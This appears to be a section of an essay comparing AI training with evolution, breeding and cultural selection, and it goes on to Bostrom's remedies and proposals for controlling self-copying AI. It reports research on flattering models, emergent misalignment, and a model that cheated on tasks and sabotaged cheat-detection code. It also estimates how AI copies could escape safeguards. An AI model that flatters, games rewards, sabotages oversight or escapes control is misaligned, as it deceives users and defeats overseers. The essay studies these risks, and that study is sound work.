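| Who can inspect and correct | Nobody | Breeders, who see behaviour | Parents and teachers, who can't change what the brain finds rewarding | Developers, who can test behaviour, partly examine the parameters, and change the data and rewards |

People in this dispute disagree about what evolution corresponds to. Soares and Yudkowsky compare it to training a model. Cannell compares it to the whole technology industry, in which engineers try many designs and keep the ones that work. Pope compares training to one person's lifetime of learning, so evolution has no close counterpart in his analogy.

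Writers can draw opposite conclusions from the difference in capacity between the human genome and an AI model. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1,000 times as much space. Soares and Yudkowsky find this extra capacity worrying. They argue that genes had so little room that the simplest way to make people seem like good friends was to make them real friends, while a model has room to learn what a friend would say in a vast number of situations without being friendly.

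*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that the same capacity to learn complicated concepts is a reason for optimism. The human genome doesn't contain the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made people want it. A language model can learn concepts such as human welfare, and developers can try to connect them to its behaviour. Both arguments are reasonable, but the capacity to learn a concept doesn't determine whether a model will care about it or merely understand it.

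Like Boudry and Friederich, the same essay prefers the comparison with dog breeding, because breeders and AI developers both choose what to reward. Human brains can make cruelty and cheating feel good, but developers can stop rewarding them in AI. But the essay admits that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who loved them more. Developers also can't directly reward a trait they don't know how to measure.

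### Evidence from trained models

A pessimistic character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the comparison with evolution because evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That defence was stronger before there were capable AI models to study. The AI company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the question, objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Soares and Yudkowsky offer an analogy where they need evidence. But some of the direct evidence supports Soares and Yudkowsky's modest claim about training.

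In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Soares and Yudkowsky compare flattery in AI to the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. The essay on selective breeding instead attributes it to the training objective, since models also learn to make people enjoy talking to them. On that view, OpenAI's reward taught the model to flatter users even though OpenAI didn't want it to.

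In a 2025 study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without disclosing them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, including answers that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect nearly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

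This effect, called emergent misalignment, can also arise from ordinary training rewards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

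Anthropic's most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to much other misbehaviour. The experiment supports both Soares and Yudkowsky's warning that training can produce behaviour nobody intended and Pope's view that the details of training matter enormously. The examples from evolution, contraception and the size of the human population, would not have led anyone to predict that changing the instructions could make so much difference.

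## Whether people can steer selection better than they can trust it

An optimist can admit that selection often does harm and corrects its errors slowly, and still argue that people who tried to control it would do worse. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for this in 1945, when he argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

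Hayek later extended the argument from prices to rules. He thought that customs such as private property and honest dealing with strangers spread because the groups that followed them became richer and more numerous, not because anyone foresaw the benefits. In a 1979 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that people needed such rules mainly to repress instincts that suited bands of fifteen to forty hunter-gatherers. The rules can therefore feel unnatural, and a reformer who abolishes one because it seems pointless may remove something everyone depends on.

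According to *Hayek's Legacy*, even Hayek distanced himself from laissez-faire and thought governments should provide and maintain the rules within which people compete.

### Cassava and inherited knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich concludes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cultural evolution is "often much smarter than we are". One of his examples is cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties contain chemicals that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre or paralysis years later. A mother who dropped the extra steps would save hours a day and see no harm until it was too late.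 The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of this example.

He also gives a test case, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Chronic cyanide poisoning from cassava is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some communities there have developed good methods, but these are spreading slowly. The case is a strong reason to respect the old Amazonian methods, but it gives much less reason to trust selection with new things, because in 400 years neither selection nor imitation has reliably solved the problem.

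Deliberate research solved a similar problem faster. Mexicans had long treated maize with an alkaline solution, which frees a vitamin that the body otherwise can't absorb. Europeans and Americans adopted the crop without the treatment. According to Slate Star Codex, about three million Americans developed a vitamin deficiency and up to 100,000 died. Scientists identified the missing vitamin in 1937, and the disease nearly disappeared from the United States after food companies began adding the vitamin to flour.

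The Tukanoans may also need less blind faith than Henrich thinks. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin point out that the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and most of the poison. Only the final wait has a hidden benefit, and it takes little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the wait changed the taste. She said it gave the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people preferred. The Tukanoans may have acquired that preference from the custom, as Mercier and Morin admit. But if people wait because they like the bread, they are safe only because the bread they prefer happens to be the safer one.

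Step-by-step improvement can also miss a good method. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, assign rough values to the cyanide removed by four steps in preparing cassava. Peeling removes 50 per cent of the cyanide, then soaking removes 31 per cent and cooking 45 per cent of what remains at each step. Grating removes none by itself, but it raises the share that soaking removes to 41 per cent. All four steps together remove about 84 per cent. A community could adopt them in 24 different orders. If it keeps only changes that help immediately, the 12 orders in which grating comes before soaking fail, because grating seems useless when it is introduced.

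In a harsher version of the model, the value of each combination is random. $N$ steps can be taken in $N!$ orders, and the chance that every step in a given order is an improvement is $1/N!$, so on average one order improves at every step. With ten steps, that is one order in about 3.6 million, and sometimes there is none.

### When inherited rules deserve trust

Hayek's and Henrich's arguments both rely on three conditions. There must be many groups with different customs, so that if one group makes a mistake, there are others it can copy or that can take its place. Circumstances must change slowly enough for better customs to spread. And if customs spread by imitation, failure must be visible, because people can't copy their healthier neighbours if they can't see who is healthier.

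Selection between groups is very slow if they don't imitate each other. Suppose a tenth of all people live in groups with a good rule, and those groups grow 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest. They will include half of all people after 23 generations, or nearly 600 years, and the rule has to remain a good one for all that time.

Zywicki, a legal scholar sympathetic to Hayek's view, says that Hayek never made completely clear what was competing, or whether better rules spread because people adopted them voluntarily. Steele (1987), in *Hayek’s Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, judged the theory by the preconditions of natural selection and found it "scarcely tenable". These objections don't refute the point about scattered knowledge, which holds even if no group ever replaced another.

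Old rules can also be bad. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, because a girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects. From the 1890s, reformers persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In many places the custom collapsed within a generation. The reformers understood what kept the custom going and changed the incentive, which is also the main idea in Bostrom's proposals for steering evolution.

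### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom asks what people could do if competition would otherwise eliminate consciousness or everything that minds enjoy. One option is to prevent harmful variants from arising. Advanced societies could probably eliminate copying errors, for instance by checking each copy of an uploaded mind against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules. Preventing all such changes would require a static society that banned experiments. It would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom calls this option a "non-starter" on its own, though he thinks laws against particular dangers, such as powerful AI with hostile goals, could help.

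The other option is to use law, tax and subsidy to change what selection favours. Suppose that minds that outsource their thinking increase their wealth by 10 per cent a year, and minds that stay whole by 6 per cent. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the whole minds will own about 2 per cent of the total after a century. A ban on outsourcing would hold everyone to 6 per cent. A tax of one fifth on the outsourcers' gains, paid to the whole minds, would let both groups grow by 8 per cent in the first year, which is why Bostrom prefers it to a ban. He would leave harmless competitors alone. Robots without consciousness could even benefit conscious minds if they produced more than they took.

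An economist might ask why anyone needs a subsidy, since people who value such minds could pay for them. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might still fail to protect them:

- **Theft.** Powerful competitors could seize the property of less productive minds, or lobby governments for laws that transfer it. They could also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet.
- **Drifting values.** Some heirs will not share their parents' values. If 1 per cent of the wealth passes to such heirs in each generation and none comes back, only 37 per cent is left after 100 generations.
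- **Free riding.** Suppose a million people would each gladly pay $10 to guarantee that worthwhile minds survive, provided that everyone else paid too. Each person's own $10 makes almost no difference, so each keeps it and nobody provides the guarantee.

A single country can't solve the problem for long. If it taxes outsourcing and grows by 8 per cent a year while an equally rich rival grows by 10, it will own only 14 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. Selection then acts between countries. Bostrom therefore argues that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level and no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. It might do little more than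 protect a few basic laws.

Bostrom himself warns that a singleton, a single authority governing the world, could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. If such an authority had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent. A singleton might also preserve honest mistakes. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and rulers who could make their values permanent might have made slavery permanent too.

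### Whether competition leaves a choice

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi separates who controls the future from how good it will be. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people per acre, so they tended to win fights over land. Farming spread without anyone choosing it for humanity, and no Stone Age people could have stopped it.

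The modern world looks less constrained. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. He argues that technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions that suit any one stage of it. Competition could regain its force if technology ever stops changing. His explanation also weakens Hayek's defence, because it means selection has had little time to test modern institutions. Hanson makes a similar argument about shared norms.

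Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its competitors. Before long-distance sailing, the Andaman Islanders had such an advantage and could go on hunting and gathering. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\cdot P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\cdot P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } C),$$

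where $G$ is a world government, $C$ coordination and $D$ a defensive advantage. Assadi offers no estimates. With probabilities of 70, 60 and 80 per cent, the lower bound is 34 per cent. Someone who gives all three the same probability can bring the bound below 5 per cent only by thinking that each has at least a 63 per cent chance of appearing if the ones before it don't. (All of this assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI.)

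Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves. Countries could secure a treaty by depositing money they would lose if they broke it, but somebody would still have to detect the breach. The winner of a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament wrote inspection software that appeared to work properly but would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

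Assadi also doubts that trying to prevent an evolutionary future is wise. If competition decides most of history, deliberate efforts may achieve little, and they could also do harm. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the rulers of a totalitarian world state would have no outside example of a better way of life. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make the regime more stable. Assadi therefore suggests that coordination between countries may be more promising than world government. He also leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. Farming shows why this is hard to judge, since it made the first farmers sicker but also made cities and modern medicine possible.

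### Proposals for evolving AI

Current proposals for AI resemble Bostrom's remedies on a smaller scale. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control which variants exist. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", because weaker control selects for systems that escape it.

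Perfect control is probably impossible. If safeguards stop 99.99 per cent of unauthorised attempts at copying and AI systems make 100,000 attempts, about ten will succeed. But an escape doesn't have to start an evolving population. As with a disease, escaped copies die out if each makes fewer than one new copy on average before somebody deletes it. Defenders would have to keep the number below one even for the copies that hide best. Central control would also require somebody with authority over computers in every country, including the computers of people who have already downloaded open-weights models. That authority would be a limited form of singleton, with some of the same dangers.

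Rana and Singh propose measures that existing regulators could begin to use. Developers of high-impact agents would test each system for the five properties that let it evolve, and would keep lineage records of changes to its prompts, memories, tools and reward models. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant. Before release, the agent would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

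These rules would make failures more visible, one of the conditions Hayek and Henrich rely on. But they are less measurable than Rana and Singh suggest, because none specifies how much variation or inheritance is too much. They also depend on developers keeping honest records, so they would do little about criminals.

*Instrumental succession* recommends the opposite emphasis. It accepts that AI systems will improve themselves and advises people to stay involved, study when they can safely give up particular oversight roles, and avoid unnecessary technical barriers. This approach would preserve more of AI's benefits, but it relies on people noticing in time that they have given up too much.

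Boudry objects to the precautionary principle that Müller and his co-authors invoke, because it counts the risks of a new technology but not the cost of going without it. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He also blames the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. (Early versions of the rice also yielded poorly, so regulation was not the only obstacle.)

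His objection applies to only part of what Müller and colleagues wrote. They quote the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. That version allows costs to be considered. They then go further, saying the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This stronger rule gives no clear answer when the remedy also has a terrible worst case, as central control does if it could lead to permanent tyranny.

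Boudry concedes that catastrophic risks may be different, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such risks. He and the three authors support a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. The ban is justified even when its drawbacks are counted, because most uses of AI don't require agents that copy themselves freely. A government could also lift the ban if it proved to be a mistake, but nobody could reliably recall the agents once they had spread.
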